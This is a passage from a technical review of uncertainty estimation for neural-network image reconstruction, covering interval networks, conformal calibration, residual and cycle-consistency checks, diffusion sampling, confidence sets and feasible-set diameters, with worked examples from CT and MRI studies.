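*Interval Neural Networks* (Oala, Heiss and colleagues, 2020) starts from a trained network and leaves its predictions unchanged. It puts an interval containing the original value around each weight and bias, then calculates how far the output could move if the weights and biases varied within these intervals.

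Consider a layer that computes ReLU(Wz + b), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Let each weight range from W_lo to W_hi and each bias from b_lo to b_hi. The input is a known image, so it has no width of its own. A positive input gives the largest result with the largest weight, and a negative input with the smallest. The bounds are therefore

upper = ReLU(W_hi·max(z, 0) + W_lo·min(z, 0) + b_hi)

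lower = ReLU(W_lo·max(z, 0) + W_hi·min(z, 0) + b_lo).

A single unit with inputs (1, 2), weights 0.6 and −0.2, and bias 0 predicts 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. Widening each weight by 0.1 and the bias by 0.05 in both directions gives the intervals [0.5, 0.7] and [−0.3, −0.1] for the weights and [−0.05, 0.05] for the bias.

- Upper bound: 0.7·1 − 0.1·2 + 0.05 = 0.55
- Lower bound: 0.5·1 − 0.3·2 − 0.05 = −0.15, which ReLU turns into 0

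The interval runs from 0 to 0.55 and contains the prediction 0.2.

The next layer receives intervals instead of numbers. After a ReLU they can't be negative, so the formulas become

upper = ReLU(max(W_hi, 0)·z_hi + min(W_hi, 0)·z_lo + b_hi)

lower = ReLU(max(W_lo, 0)·z_lo + min(W_lo, 0)·z_hi + b_lo).

When a weight is negative, the upper bound comes from the lower end of the incoming interval, and the lower bound from the upper end. For example, if the next unit has a weight in [−0.5, −0.3] and a bias of exactly 1, its upper bound is 1 − 0.3·0 = 1 and its lower bound is 1 − 0.5·0.55 = 0.725. With the original weight of −0.4, its prediction is 0.92.

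After the last layer, every pixel has a lower bound Φ_lo(z), the original prediction Φ(z) and an upper bound Φ_hi(z). The uncertainty score is the width of the interval:

u(z) = Φ_hi(z) − Φ_lo(z).

The bounds, which Oala and colleagues call exact, are always valid but can be wider than necessary over several layers. Suppose a hidden value h lies in [0, 0.55] and later layers compute h − h. The result is always 0, but interval arithmetic treats the two copies as independent and gives [−0.55, 0.55]. In deep networks the intervals can grow exponentially. The researchers deal with this by training slowly or by widening only the later layers (the last 8 in Macdonald and colleagues' denoiser and the last 12 in their CT network).

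### How training sets the width

Weight intervals chosen by hand would say nothing about real errors, so training fits them to pairs of input images z and true images x. It minimises the sum over all pairs of

‖max(x − Φ_hi(z), 0)‖₂² + ‖max(Φ_lo(z) − x, 0)‖₂² + β·‖Φ_hi(z) − Φ_lo(z)‖₁.

The squared terms penalise true values above the upper bound and below the lower bound. The last term penalises width, because otherwise the intervals could cover the whole intensity range. A larger β strengthens this penalty and gives tighter intervals.

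For example, suppose the true pixel value for a certain input is 0.5 half the time and 0.6 half the time. If the bounds can move freely, the interval from 0.5 + β to 0.6 − β minimizes the loss. With β = 0.02, that interval is [0.52, 0.58], which contains neither true value.

The interval covers rare values less well. If the pixel is nearly always 0.5, and 0.6 only once in 100 cases, the upper bound is 0.55 with β = 0.001 and 0.5 with β = 0.002. Even with the β of 0.0001 that Macdonald and colleagues used for CT, the value 0.6 does not widen the interval if it occurs in fewer than one in 2,000 such cases. A rare lesion in the training set may therefore have no effect on the interval.

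Oala and colleagues suggest setting β close to the network's mean absolute error. They seem to apply this loosely, since their CT network had a root-mean-square error near 0.027, about 270 times the β they used.

The method requires fairly little extra computation. Fitting the CT intervals took 15 passes through the training data, after 400 for the original network, and computing the bounds takes about twice as much computation as one ordinary run. The intervals also indicate the likely direction of the error. If the prediction lies near the lower bound, the true value is more likely to be above the prediction than below it. In Oala and colleagues' CT test, the true value lay on the wider side of the interval in 57% of cases overall and in up to 72% where the interval was most lopsided.

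The arithmetic also shows what the score can respond to. For a first-layer unit, the width before ReLU is

Σⱼ (W_hi,ⱼ − W_lo,ⱼ)·|zⱼ| + (b_hi − b_lo).

The bias part of the width is the same for every input, so it can account for a constant level of noise. This is why interval networks reacted to the noise that dropout missed in the one-dimensional test. ProbOut also reacted, but less. The rest of the width grows with the size of the unit's inputs. In the example, it is 0.2·1 + 0.2·2 = 0.6. Adding the bias part of 0.1 gives 0.7, which ReLU cuts to 0.55. Doubling the inputs to (2, 4) widens the final interval to 1.05, although larger inputs are not necessarily less certain.

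An unfamiliar structure or a perturbation therefore raises the score if it strongly activates units with wide intervals. It need not do so. Changing the example's inputs from (1, 2) to (1.1, 1.9) raises the prediction from 0.2 to 0.28, but the width before ReLU stays at 0.7. (The final interval does widen, to 0.63, because ReLU now cuts off less of it.)

### The coverage bound

The loss leads to a bound on how often the true value lies far outside the interval. Write E for the average over the training distribution. If training reaches a point where moving the upper bound no longer reduces the loss, then

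2·E[max(x − Φ_hi(z), 0)] = β,

so the true value exceeds the upper bound by β/2 on average. Markov's inequality limits how often a non-negative quantity can be much larger than its average. Here, the true value can exceed the upper bound by λβ or more with probability at most (β/2)/(λβ) = 1/(2λ). The same holds below the lower bound. For any pixel i and any λ > 0,

P(Φ_lo(z)ᵢ − λβ < xᵢ < Φ_hi(z)ᵢ + λβ) ≥ 1 − 1/λ.

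With β = 0.0001 and λ = 20, the interval contains the true value with probability at least 95% after being widened by only 0.002 at each end.

The bound gives no useful guarantee for the interval before widening, because at λ = 1 the guaranteed probability is zero. In Oala and colleagues' tests, the unwidened intervals contained 76% of the true values for CT and 89% for the one-dimensional signals.

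The probability is also an average over inputs. The main text of the 2020 paper states the bound for each input, but the proof in its appendix establishes only the average. A weaker result holds for individual inputs. For a share of at least 1 − 1/(λa) of them, the chance of a miss is at most a. With λ = 20 and a = 5%, that share is zero, so the result guarantees nothing. To guarantee a chance of a miss of at most 5% for 95% of inputs, λ must be 400, which increases the widening from 0.002 to 0.04.

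The bound doesn't imply Oala and colleagues' conclusion that a pixel with a small score is very probably correct to within a small error. The 5% of pixels that may fall outside their intervals (about 13,000 in a 512 × 512 image) could all be pixels with narrow intervals. Experiments are needed to show whether narrow intervals mark accurate pixels.

### Quantile regression and conformal calibration

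Quantile regression trains a network to output the ends of an interval directly. For the 95% quantile, the network should output a value a that the true pixel value x exceeds only 5% of the time. The loss that achieves this, called the pinball loss, is

q·(x − a) if x ≥ a, and (1 − q)·(a − x) if x < a.

With q = 0.95, the loss penalizes a guess that is too low 19 times as much as one that is too high by the same amount, so the best a has 5% of the true values above it. Outputs for the 5% and 95% quantiles together form a 90% interval. With the pinball loss, the best bound depends on how often true values lie beyond it, whereas with the interval network's squared penalty it also depends on how far beyond they lie.

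A trained network's quantiles can still be wrong. Conformal calibration corrects them using images held out of training. Angelopoulos, Kohli and colleagues (2022), in *Image-to-Image Regression with Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification and Applications in Imaging*, multiply all the interval lengths by a single factor k:

[Φ(z) − k·l(z), Φ(z) + k·u(z)],

where l and u are the network's lower and upper lengths. They start with a large k, reduce it in small steps, and keep the last value for which

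share of true pixels missed + √(log(1/δ)/(2n)) ≤ α.

Here n is the number of calibration images and α is the tolerated share of missed pixels. The square root is a safety margin for the limited sample size. In one of the tests, with 3,474 knee MRI slices and δ = 0.1, the margin is 0.018, so for α = 10% the intervals may miss at most 8.2% of the calibration pixels. With 100 images the margin would be 0.107, which exceeds the 10% allowed. The researchers used a tighter formula in their experiments.

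With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of calibration images, the expected share of missed pixels in a new image is at most α. This guarantee holds only if the new image comes from the same distribution as the calibration images.

This guarantee assumes much less about the network than the bound for interval networks does. Conformal calibration doesn't assume that training reached a minimum, and it measures errors on images outside the training set, where networks usually do worse. The guarantee holds even for a badly trained network, though the intervals will be wide. Calibration requires a set of images with known ground truth. It works with any score, so it can also be combined with interval networks. Ye, Li and colleagues (2025), in *QUTCC*, calibrated dropout and ensembles this way. In their tests, dropout took 28 to 47 times as long per image as their own method, and ensembles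 took about ten times as long to train.

QUTCC avoids stretching every interval by the same factor k. Its network takes the desired quantile as an extra input. Calibration then adjusts the quantiles, for example from 5% and 95% to 6% and 97%, which changes the interval by a different amount at each pixel. This helps when the noise varies across the image. In denoising with Poisson noise, intervals in the brightest parts of the image had an average length of 0.187, compared with 0.302 for the single-factor method.

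### Where the missed pixels are

Conformal calibration and the interval bound both limit the average share of missed pixels but not their location. In a 512 × 512 image, a 30 × 30 pixel nodule covers 0.34% of the pixels. A method that is allowed to miss 10% of pixels could miss the whole nodule in every scan and still meet that limit.

Teneggi, Stayman and Sulam (2025), in *Conformal Risk Control for Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Computed Tomography*, found a version of this problem on CT scans. They trained a network to output the 10% and 90% quantiles, and calibrated by adding a margin to both ends. Their results for denoising on one of two datasets, with a limit of 10%, were:

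| Calibration | True pixels missed | Mean interval length |
|---|---|---|
| One margin for all pixels | 9.5% | 49 HU |
| Separate margins for four fixed groups of pixels | 9.7% | 40 HU |
| Separate margins for organs | 9.8% | 37 HU |
| Separate margins, with a 10% limit for each organ | 5.5% | 50 HU |

All four methods kept to the limit. In a similar test on FBP images cleaned by a U-Net, only the method with a limit for each organ met that limit in every organ. The others met the overall limit by missing fewer pixels than it allows in the background and more in the organs. Setting a limit for each organ prevents this, but it makes the intervals longer and requires another network to outline the organs. Each limit still applies to an average over the organ, so a small lesion in the liver can fall outside its intervals without affecting the liver's result much.

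### Bounds on a clinical quantity

Doctors often need a single number from a scan, such as the volume of a lung, and intervals for separate pixels don't provide one. Cheung, Netherton and colleagues (2025), in *Metric-Guided Conformal Bounds for Probabilistic Image Reconstruction*, calibrate the number itself. Their method has four steps:

1. Produce many reconstructions of the same scan and compute the number, called the metric, from each.
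2. Take the 5% and 95% quantiles of these values.
3. On calibration scans with known true images, measure how far the true metric falls below the lower quantile or above the upper one.
4. Move both ends of the new patient's interval by amounts that would have been enough for about 95% of the calibration scans at each end.

If the quantiles for a new patient are 40 and 50, and the adjustments computed from the calibration scans are 3 and 5, the interval is 37 to 55.

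The fat mass experiment used a diffusion model to reconstruct each chest slice 100 times from only 15 projections. The radiotherapy planning experiment used 50 projections and ten reconstructions per patient from a network fitted to each scan. The target was 90% coverage, meaning that 90% of the intervals should contain the true metric.

| Metric | Calibrated metric | Uncalibrated metric | Calibrated pixels |
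|---|---|---|---|
| Fat mass | 90.2% | 80.4% | 31.6% |
| Maximum heart dose | 93.2% | 57.6% | 65.0% |
| Right lung volume | 93.0% | 17.6% | 0% |

The pixel intervals performed poorly even though the researchers had calibrated them. For fat mass, they were three times as long as the calibrated metric intervals but contained the true value less than a third of the time. This is partly because a pixel counts as fat only if its value is between −150 and −50 HU. Raising every pixel to its upper bound can push real fat out of that range and bring other tissue into it, so the fat masses from the upper- and lower-bound images may not bracket the true value.

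The method can also flag a believable reconstruction whose metric falls outside the interval. But someone has to choose the metric in advance, and a correct bound on fat mass does not rule out an invented nodule. *Minimax Multi-Target Conformal Prediction with Applications to Imaging Inverse Problems* (2025) extends the idea to several metrics at once and tests it on MRI.

The radiotherapy results come from only 40 patients, with 30 used for calibration and 10 for testing in each random split. The fat-mass test used 795 slices from 265 patients, apparently split by slice rather than by patient, so slices from one patient could be in both the calibration and test sets. That would make the two sets more alike than they would be in a hospital.

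### When a new scan is unlike the old ones

Conformal calibration requires the new scan and the calibration scans to be exchangeable, meaning that nothing systematic would distinguish the new scan if they were all shuffled together. Oala and colleagues consider conformal prediction of limited use because this rarely holds in practice. But their own bound holds only for the distribution of the training images, so it similarly requires new scans to resemble those images.

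Even when the assumption holds, standard conformal coverage is an average over a population, not a guarantee for the individual patient being scanned. Gätzner and Kirschner (2026) stress this limitation in *Principled Confidence Estimation for Deep Computed Tomography* and instead build confidence sets from each object's measurements.

Atypical inputs break the assumption when they are more common in use than in calibration. Suppose 1% of calibration scans show metal implants, and the intervals miss 60% of the pixels in those scans and 9.4% in the rest. The average miss rate is 9.9%, which meets a 10% limit. If the hospital then uses the same system in an orthopaedic clinic where half the patients have implants, the average rises to about 35%. New calibration scans from the clinic would restore the guarantee, but they need reference images, which are hard to get, and the clinic could never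 collect enough for a tumour it sees once in ten years.

Coverage fails more severely on adversarial inputs, because they can be so rare in the calibration distribution that they don't affect the average. Gandikota and colleagues' 1% attack increased the typical error of a post-processing U-Net about sevenfold. If errors are roughly Gaussian, intervals just long enough to contain 90% of the true values on clean scans would miss about 80% under this attack.

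A small attack may not push an image over the limit. Macdonald and colleagues attacked CT images so that a false dark square of 50 × 50 pixels appeared, covering less than 1% of the image. If the intervals miss 8% of the pixels in the clean image, they miss at most 9% after the attack, even if they fail at every pixel of the square.

Macdonald and colleagues found that the scores often rose at false structures even when the guarantee no longer applied. Ye and colleagues show an MRI example in which a hallucination coincides with a region of high uncertainty, but they warn that their method may give low uncertainty to mistakes on rare or unfamiliar data. Macdonald and colleagues' attack was fairly easy to detect because it was designed only to change the image. An attacker with access to the interval network could add the interval width to the objective and search for a perturbation that changes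 the image without widening the intervals.

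## Uncertainty checks that use the measured data

An image that contradicts the scan's measurements must be wrong somewhere. Unlike the scores in the previous section, the checks in this section test for such contradictions, so they need the forward operator A and the recorded data, which CT manufacturers seldom release.

### The residual

The simplest check applies A to the reconstruction x̂ and subtracts the recorded data, which gives the residual r = Ax̂ − y. Even the true image has a residual, because y contains noise, so what matters is whether r is larger than the noise can explain. After the logarithm, a ray that delivers 100 photons has a standard deviation of 0.1, and one that delivers 10,000 has 0.01. A mismatch of 0.05 is unremarkable for the first ray and alarming for the second. The check therefore divides each mismatch by the standard deviation σᵢ of its reading:

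χ² = Σᵢ (rᵢ/σᵢ)².

For the true image, this sum is close to the number of readings. A much larger sum means that the image is inconsistent with the data, or that A or the noise model is wrong. A much smaller sum means that the image has been fitted to the noise.

Keeping the residual small prevents some errors. *FORCE-Interior* (2026) studies interior CT, in which the X-rays cover only a region inside the body. It reconstructs the image with a generative network that adjusts the image at every step to match the measurements better. Removing this adjustment markedly increased the errors in lesion contrast and density on 20 low-dose slices with annotated lesions.

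But the residual can't reveal an error in the null space, as the two-pixel example showed, and errors that barely change the projections are nearly as hard to detect. The CT attack study by Gandikota and colleagues shows how bad an image can get before its residual reveals the error. The last column below compares each image's projections with the attacked sinogram, the only one a hospital would have.

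| Reconstruction | Match with true image (dB) | Match with sinogram (dB) |
|---|---|---|
| FBP + U-Net, no attack | 35.5 | 36.5 |
| FBP + U-Net, 1% attack | 18.4 | 35.7 |
| Learned Primal-Dual, no attack | 35.7 | 36.5 |
| Learned Primal-Dual, 1% attack | 9.5 | 25.5 |
| Learned Primal-Dual, 5% attack | 0.36 | 28.7 |
| FBP, 5% attack | 13.0 | 28.3 |

At 0.36 dB, the typical pixel is wrong by almost the whole brightness range, but the typical sinogram reading is off by less than 4% of its range. A threshold could still catch this image, because its data fit of 28.7 dB is clearly worse than the usual 36.5 dB. The U-Net is more worrying, because the 1% attack made its typical pixel error seven times as large but increased its mismatch with the sinogram by only 9%. Ranking the images by residual also gives the wrong order, since Learned Primal-Dual's worst image fits its data better than the less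 damaged one at 9.5 dB does.

These errors need not lie exactly in the null space. For example, if neighbouring pixels alternate between too bright and too dark, the errors nearly cancel along most rays. Gandikota and colleagues describe the ruined images as typical of reconstruction without regularisation, a rule that suppresses such patterns.

The residual, or mismatch with the sinogram, is almost useless for detecting the attacks on single nodules. With the U-Net, the 1% attack made the typical error inside the nodule more than six times as large but increased the residual by less than 1%.

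In denoising, the residual is what the network removed, with its sign reversed. If it looks like an object instead of noise, the network may have removed a real structure. The residual does not reveal the false atomic column described earlier, because the noisy image contained a bright cluster there and the network kept it, so the residual there was small.

### Cycle consistency

Huang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Cycle Consistency-based Uncertainty Quantification of Neural Networks in Inverse Imaging Problems*, turn the residual check into a loop. They reconstruct an image, compute the measurements it would produce, reconstruct those, and repeat:

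x̂₀ = R(y), y₁ = Ax̂₀, x̂₁ = R(y₁), y₂ = Ax̂₁, …

The score depends on how much the images and the measurements change from one round to the next.

The theory behind it assumes that the network recovers every true image from noiseless data, so R(Ax) = x, and that one pass through the loop multiplies the distance between two images by at most L. If the first reconstruction has an error of size E, the second is at most L·E from the true image. The change between them is then at most (1 + L)·E and, if L is below 1, at least (1 − L)·E. With L = 0.5 and E = 1, for example, the change lies between 0.5 and 1.5. A large change therefore indicates a large error, and computing the change doesn't require the true image.

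Each later change is at most L times the one before. Huang and colleagues therefore fit the curve kⁿ·u + b to the sizes of the changes, once for the images and once for the measurements. Here n is the round, u estimates the error and b estimates the network's bias. A small classifier takes the two values of u, the two values of b and the size of the ordinary residual y₁ − y, and labels the input as normal or unusual.

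The first assumption, R(Ax) = x, excludes the hardest case, where two true images have the same data, because it can't hold for both. Suppose the true image is (2,0), the two-pixel scanner reads 2, and the network turns every reading of 2 into (0,2). The projection of (0,2) is also 2, so the network returns (0,2) in every round, and the loop gives no sign that both pixels are wrong.

Huang and colleagues tested the method on photographs and microscope images, not on CT. In the first test, a network removed motion blur, and the classifier was trained to detect inputs with added Gaussian noise. Its accuracy was 85.0% on equal numbers of normal and noisy inputs, and 98.0% with salt-and-pepper noise, which was not in its training data. A classifier that used only the ordinary residual reached 60.0% and 63.5%, respectively.

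The salt-and-pepper result overstates the loop's benefit, though. The paper also reports the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen corrupted input scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. For salt-and-pepper noise, the residual alone had an AUC of 1.000, so it already separated the two groups perfectly, and only the threshold learned from Gaussian noise was wrong. The benefit is clearer for Gaussian noise, where the loop raised the AUC from 0.68 to 0.92.

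The second test used networks that sharpen low-resolution images, one each for anime, microscope slides and faces. The classifier was again trained with added noise as the only example of an unfamiliar input. With the anime network, it classified 97.1% of microscope images and 89.1% of faces as unfamiliar. Its accuracy on unfamiliar images was 74.3% for the microscopy network and 80.9% for the face network.

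Both tests check whether an input is unusual, not whether the output is wrong. In one experiment, however, Huang and colleagues predicted the size of the error. A linear formula fitted to images with Gaussian noise accounted for 81% of the variation in error under salt-and-pepper noise. All the images came from a single scene, and they warn that such a formula may not work on more varied images. They also say the loop may miss photorealistic hallucinations.

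### The spread of diffusion samples

A diffusion method can produce many images from one sinogram. Ideally, it draws them from the posterior distribution

p(x | y) ∝ p₀(x)·exp(−½·χ²(x)),

where p₀(x) is the probability that the trained model assigns to x as an image and χ² is the weighted residual from above. An image is probable if it resembles the training images and also fits the data. To make an uncertainty map, one keeps the sinogram fixed, runs the method several times with different random noise, and takes the standard deviation at each pixel. The runs should agree where the data settle the value, and vary where only the training images constrain it.

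Barba, Kirschner and Béjar (2026), in *Conditional Diffusion Posterior Alignment for Sparse-View CT Reconstruction*, tested such a map on walnuts scanned from 20 views. The standard deviation had a correlation of 0.68 with the error. With a suitable threshold, the map flagged 91.3% of the worst 5% of voxels (three-dimensional pixels) and 9.2% of the rest. For every 1,000 voxels, that is about 46 of the 50 worst and 87 others, so roughly two thirds of the flagged voxels were not among the worst.

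The samples also seem to vary too little. On average, the error was about 1.42 times the standard deviation. If the true image behaved like one more sample, and the values were roughly Gaussian, the ratio would be closer to 0.8.

A change in the algorithm can remove most of the spread between samples without making the images more accurate. Barba and colleagues replaced their method's data-consistency step with one that also smooths between neighbouring slices. Single images scored about 32.6 dB with either version, but averaging several samples gained only 0.27 dB with the new step, compared with 2.00 dB for the original method. Averaging cancels only the errors that differ between samples. If both averages used ten samples, those errors made up about 41% of the squared error in the original method and only 7% in the modified one. The other 93% of the modified method's error was common to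 all the samples, so a map of their spread can't show it. Barba and colleagues explain that the new step depends only on the fixed measurements and pulls every run towards nearly the same image.

The developer's settings affect the spread in other methods too. Brinkmann and colleagues add random changes in the directions that the scan measures poorly. Their filter keeps a fraction γ/(μ + γ) of each random component, where μ is the scan's sensitivity to that component relative to the noise. With γ = 1, a null-space component (μ = 0) passes in full and one with μ = 99 shrinks to 1%. The filter concentrates the variation in the poorly measured directions, but the developer sets its overall size with a separate parameter. They describe the algorithm as a practical procedure, not an exact sampler of the posterior.

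Even with an exact sampler, all the samples can show the same false structure, because the posterior depends on the prior p₀. If every training image with sum 2 was (2,0), every sample for a reading of 2 will be (2,0), and the standard deviation will be zero. An object that is (0,2) will then be reconstructed as (2,0) with no warning. The same can happen to a patient whose anatomy was missing from the training set, if the difference barely changes the measured data.

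### Likelihood-based confidence sets

In February 2026, Gätzner and Kirschner proposed a check with a guarantee that doesn't depend on the training images. It sorts all possible images into those that the photon counts allow and those that they rule out. For a candidate image x, the negative log-likelihood

L_t(x) = −Σₛ log pₓ(yₛ), summed over the views s = 1 to t,

measures how badly x explains the first t views. Here pₓ(yₛ) is the Poisson probability of the recorded counts if x were the object. The confidence set contains every image with

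L_t(x) ≤ β_t + log(1/δ),

where δ is the tolerated failure rate, usually 5%.

The new idea is how to choose β_t. Before each view arrives, the network reconstructs an image from the earlier views and predicts the next one. β_t is the total negative log-likelihood of these predictions:

β_t = −Σₛ log p(yₛ), using the image reconstructed from views 1 to s − 1.

If a single reading is 100 photons and the previous reconstruction predicted 110, then at δ = 5% a candidate image stays in the set if its log-likelihood is no more than log 20, or about 3.0, below that of the prediction. An image that implies 125 photons is 2.2 below and stays in the set, while one that implies 130 is 3.3 below and is excluded. If the network had predicted 150, both would have stayed. Poorer predictions therefore make the set larger, but it remains valid.

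The guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true image x* belongs to the set after every view. To see why, consider the ratio of the probability that the predictions gave to the recorded counts to the probability under x*. It starts at 1. Each new view multiplies it by a factor whose average is

Σ_y p_x*(y) · [p_predicted(y) / p_x*(y)] = Σ_y p_predicted(y) = 1,

so the ratio has no tendency to grow. Ville's inequality, which extends Markov's inequality to a whole sequence, says that such a ratio ever reaches 1/δ with probability at most δ. The true image drops out of the set only if the ratio exceeds 1/δ.

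Unlike the conformal guarantee, this one applies to the individual object in the scanner. It needs no calibration scans, and it still holds if the object is unlike anything in the training data, because poor predictions only enlarge the set. But it requires the counts to follow the Poisson model, which they no longer do if an attacker alters the sinogram.

A diffusion model can supply several predictions for each view. Gätzner and Kirschner average the probabilities from 16 samples instead of averaging the images. One good sample then keeps the average probability reasonably high, while an averaged image has blurred edges that fit the next view poorly.

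The tests used simulated scans of computer chips, fibre composites and lungs, with 100 test images of each and ten noise patterns per image. For every method, the true image fell outside the set in fewer than 5% of runs. Diffusion gave the smallest sets. At the highest dose, the diffusion-based set for the chip images usually excluded a copy of the true image rotated by one degree, while the FBP-based set could still contain copies rotated by more than four degrees.

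The sets are far from tight at high doses. For the chip images, β_t exceeded the true image's negative log-likelihood by about 44,000, so the 3.0 contributed by δ is negligible. With 190 views of 128 readings each, that gap is large enough for the set to include an image whose predictions miss every reading by about 1.9 standard deviations. This error is still small in absolute terms, at about 1% of the count for an unblocked ray.

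Gätzner and Kirschner detect hallucinations by generating diffusion samples and labeling every sample outside the set a hallucination. The rejected samples had clearly lower PSNR than the accepted ones. They got the most rejections from a model they had deliberately made less consistent with the data.

The label is misleading for both rejected and accepted samples. A rejected sample is very probably not the exact true image, but hardly any reconstruction is, and a slight brightness error could be the cause. Acceptance tells us even less, because null-space errors don't change L_t either. Gätzner and Kirschner say that an accepted image may contain artifacts and that they have no guarantee about how many false images the test rejects. They also appear to have run this test with all 200 views of a 128 × 128 image, which gives more readings than pixels and so limits null-space errors. It would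 be useful to repeat the test on a sparse-view scan.

The set can also produce an uncertainty map. One version pushes eight copies of an image as far apart as possible while keeping them all in the set, then records the range of values at each pixel. These ranges contained about 99% of the true pixel values but were very wide, because nothing requires the copies to look realistic. A second version uses a diffusion model to keep the copies realistic. Its intervals are much narrower and still have high coverage, but the guarantee no longer applies to them.

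### Feasible sets

None of these checks establishes which other realistic images would have fitted the same scan. In May 2026, Iagaru and colleagues made that question the starting point. They choose a set M of realistic images and a noise limit ε, and define the feasible set of the data y as

F_y = {x in M : ‖Ax − y‖ < ε}.

The diameter of F_y, diam(F_y), is the largest distance between any two of its members. The worst-case kernel size is the largest diameter over all possible data, so it describes the whole imaging problem rather than one scan.

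Suppose the two-pixel scanner reads 2 and M contains only (2,0) and (0,2). Both images fit this reading. If distance is the sum of the absolute pixel differences, the diameter is 4. Any single output is at least 2 away from one of the two images, so the worst-case error of every method is at least half the diameter. Returning (1,1) achieves this limit, but (1,1) isn't in M. A method that returns only realistic images that fit the data can be wrong by 4.

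The diameter also limits the size of hallucinations. Suppose a method's outputs always belong to M and fit their data to within ε. If the method turns x into x + d, both images fit the same data to within ε, so d can't be larger than diam(F_y), and ‖Ad‖ can't exceed 2ε. If an image passes the residual check, a detail d with ‖Ad‖ > 2ε therefore can't be a hallucination.

For such a method, Iagaru and colleagues also prove exactly when a false detail d appears. With η at most half the size of d, the method hallucinates d on x, for a chosen set of noise patterns, if and only if

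1. for at least one suitably shifted noise pattern, it returns exactly x + d from the data of x + d, and
2. for all the shifted patterns, its output from those data is within η of x + d.

The shift −Ad turns the data of x + d into the data of x, so a network that still returns x + d after the shift is accurate if the true image is x + d and wrong if it is x. The test therefore doesn't require the true image. A researcher can take the network's output as x + d, compute its data, add noise and check whether the network keeps returning that output. If it does, and M contains a sufficiently different x with nearly the same data, the network would have returned this output for x too. This shows that an error is possible, though the output may still match the patient's anatomy.

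Another of their theorems applies to diffusion samples. Suppose two feasible images are 10 apart, and all the samples are realistic, fit the data and lie within 2 of one another. By the triangle inequality, at least one of the two feasible images is 5 or more from any sample we pick. If that image is the true object, every sample contains roughly the same false content. Close agreement between samples is therefore reassuring only if the feasible set is also small.

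### Computing the diameter

Nobody can list every realistic image, so Iagaru and colleagues estimate the diameter from a dataset. Their first algorithm computes Axₙ for each image xₙ, records which measurements the image fits to within ε, and then computes the distances between images that fit the same measurement. The second algorithm takes the largest of these distances for each measurement.

Because the dataset contains only some of the realistic images, the result can underestimate the true diameter but never overestimate it. Iagaru and colleagues prove that it converges to the true diameter as the number of images grows, if the sampling can reach every part of M. If the search finds two feasible images 6 apart, every method has an error of at least 3 on at least one of them. If it finds fewer than two feasible images, it gives no bound on the error.

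They propose two ways to use this on a new scan. The first shows a person the two most different images that fit the data, without using a network. The second tests one detail in a finished reconstruction. The user chooses a replacement, such as healthy tissue for a suspected cyst, and pastes in its invisible part, as in the MRI cyst experiment. If the result looks realistic and means something different, both versions fit the measured data and the user shouldn't trust the detail. If it looks wrong, that replacement would have changed the measured data. The second method requires a linear forward operator.

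### Experiments on digits, brains and satellite images

The experiment with handwritten digits shows how noise leads to hallucinations. No two digits in the collection have identical low-resolution versions, so the worst-case kernel size without noise is zero. This explains why the network trained without noise did so well. But the closest low-resolution pairs are only 0.2 to 0.4 apart, so noise of size 0.3 is enough to make some of them indistinguishable.

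The same experiment shows a weakness in the definition of hallucination, which is that a person still has to decide what size η counts. The definition held for sizes between 0.70 and 0.90 when the network turned a 4 into a 9, but it also held for sizes between 0.17 and 0.37 when the network reconstructed a 7 correctly.

The search for natural pairs failed for MRI, so Iagaru and colleagues made 2,000 pairs by replacing the central ventricle in brain scans. They kept 1,686 after removing pairs whose data were dissimilar or whose reconstructions did not fit or differed too much. The larger of the U-Net's two errors on each pair was usually above half the distance between the two images but of the same order of magnitude. It sometimes exceeded the full distance, which can happen because the two images are only a small part of the feasible set.

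The automatic search worked best on satellite images, where a diffusion model sharpens the resolution from 10 metres to 2.5 metres. The dataset has only 179 image pairs, so Iagaru and colleagues cut them into more than 160,000 small patches to search. For many patches, they found clearly different versions that fit the same data. The model's errors were close to the lower limit, which suggests that it was producing a blurred compromise between these versions.

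Splitting images into patches ignores each patch's surroundings, which can make the feasible set larger than it would be for whole images and the estimated minimum error too high. For example, a patch of farmland may fit the data in the middle of a forest, where farmland is unlikely. The method should transfer to denoising, where each pixel has its own measurement, but it won't transfer easily to CT, because every ray crosses the whole image and no reading belongs to a single patch. Iagaru and colleagues report no CT experiments.

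### The choice of realistic images

The theory's results depend on which images M contains. If M contained every possible image, the null space would make almost any scan look highly ambiguous. If it contained only healthy scans, the search would never find a tumour as an alternative, and the scan would look safe. Rare conditions are the most likely to be missing from a dataset, so the automatic search is weakest for atypical patients. The manual procedure partly avoids this problem because a radiologist can paste in a rare lesion, though it can test only lesions that someone has thought of.

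The diameter also depends on the distance measure and the noise limit ε. A larger ε admits more images, and Iagaru and colleagues had no established value for MRI.

### What each check needs and judges

A large residual is evidence that a particular image is wrong, but a large feasible set only means that many images fit the scan's measurements, and the reconstructed image may still be correct.

| Check | Needs besides A and y | Judges |
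|---|---|---|
| Residual | Noise level of each reading | One reconstruction |
| Cycle consistency | The network, plus examples of normal and corrupted inputs | One network's behaviour on one input |
| Diffusion spread | A diffusion model trained on suitable images | The ambiguity of one scan, according to that model |
| Confidence set | Raw photon counts, a correct noise model and a new reconstruction before each view | Any candidate image for one scan |
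| Feasible-set diameter | A set of realistic images, a noise limit and a distance measure | The problem itself, for every method at once |
| Replacing a detail | A linear A, a reconstruction and a person to choose the detail and judge the result | One detail in one reconstruction |

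## How an uncertainty map is scored against ground truth

Testing an uncertainty map requires images with known errors and a metric for how well the map matches those errors. The same map can look excellent or useless depending on the choice of images and metric.

### What can serve as truth

The most direct choice of ground truth is the error map, |x̂ − x|, the absolute difference between the network's output and the reference image. It includes every kind of error, so slight blur along all the ribs can outweigh one false nodule. It also includes any errors in the reference. If the output is exactly right but the reference has Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 20 HU, the error map averages 16 HU.

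When researchers insert an unfamiliar object into a scan, they can use a mask as the ground truth, with 1 at the altered pixels and 0 elsewhere. Oala and colleagues did this with the silhouette of a dove. Such a mask records where the input changed, not where the output is wrong. An uncertainty map is therefore rewarded for high scores on the dove even if the network reconstructs it perfectly, and penalized for high scores on real errors elsewhere. For adversarial attacks, Oala and colleagues used the change in the output at each pixel, which avoids this problem.

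Experts can also mark hallucinations by hand, but they often disagree. In *HalluGen* (Kim, Tregidgo and colleagues, 2025), two experts labeled patches in 50 images. Their agreement had a Cohen's kappa of 0.30, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If two people would agree on half the patches by chance, a kappa of 0.30 means they agree on 65%.

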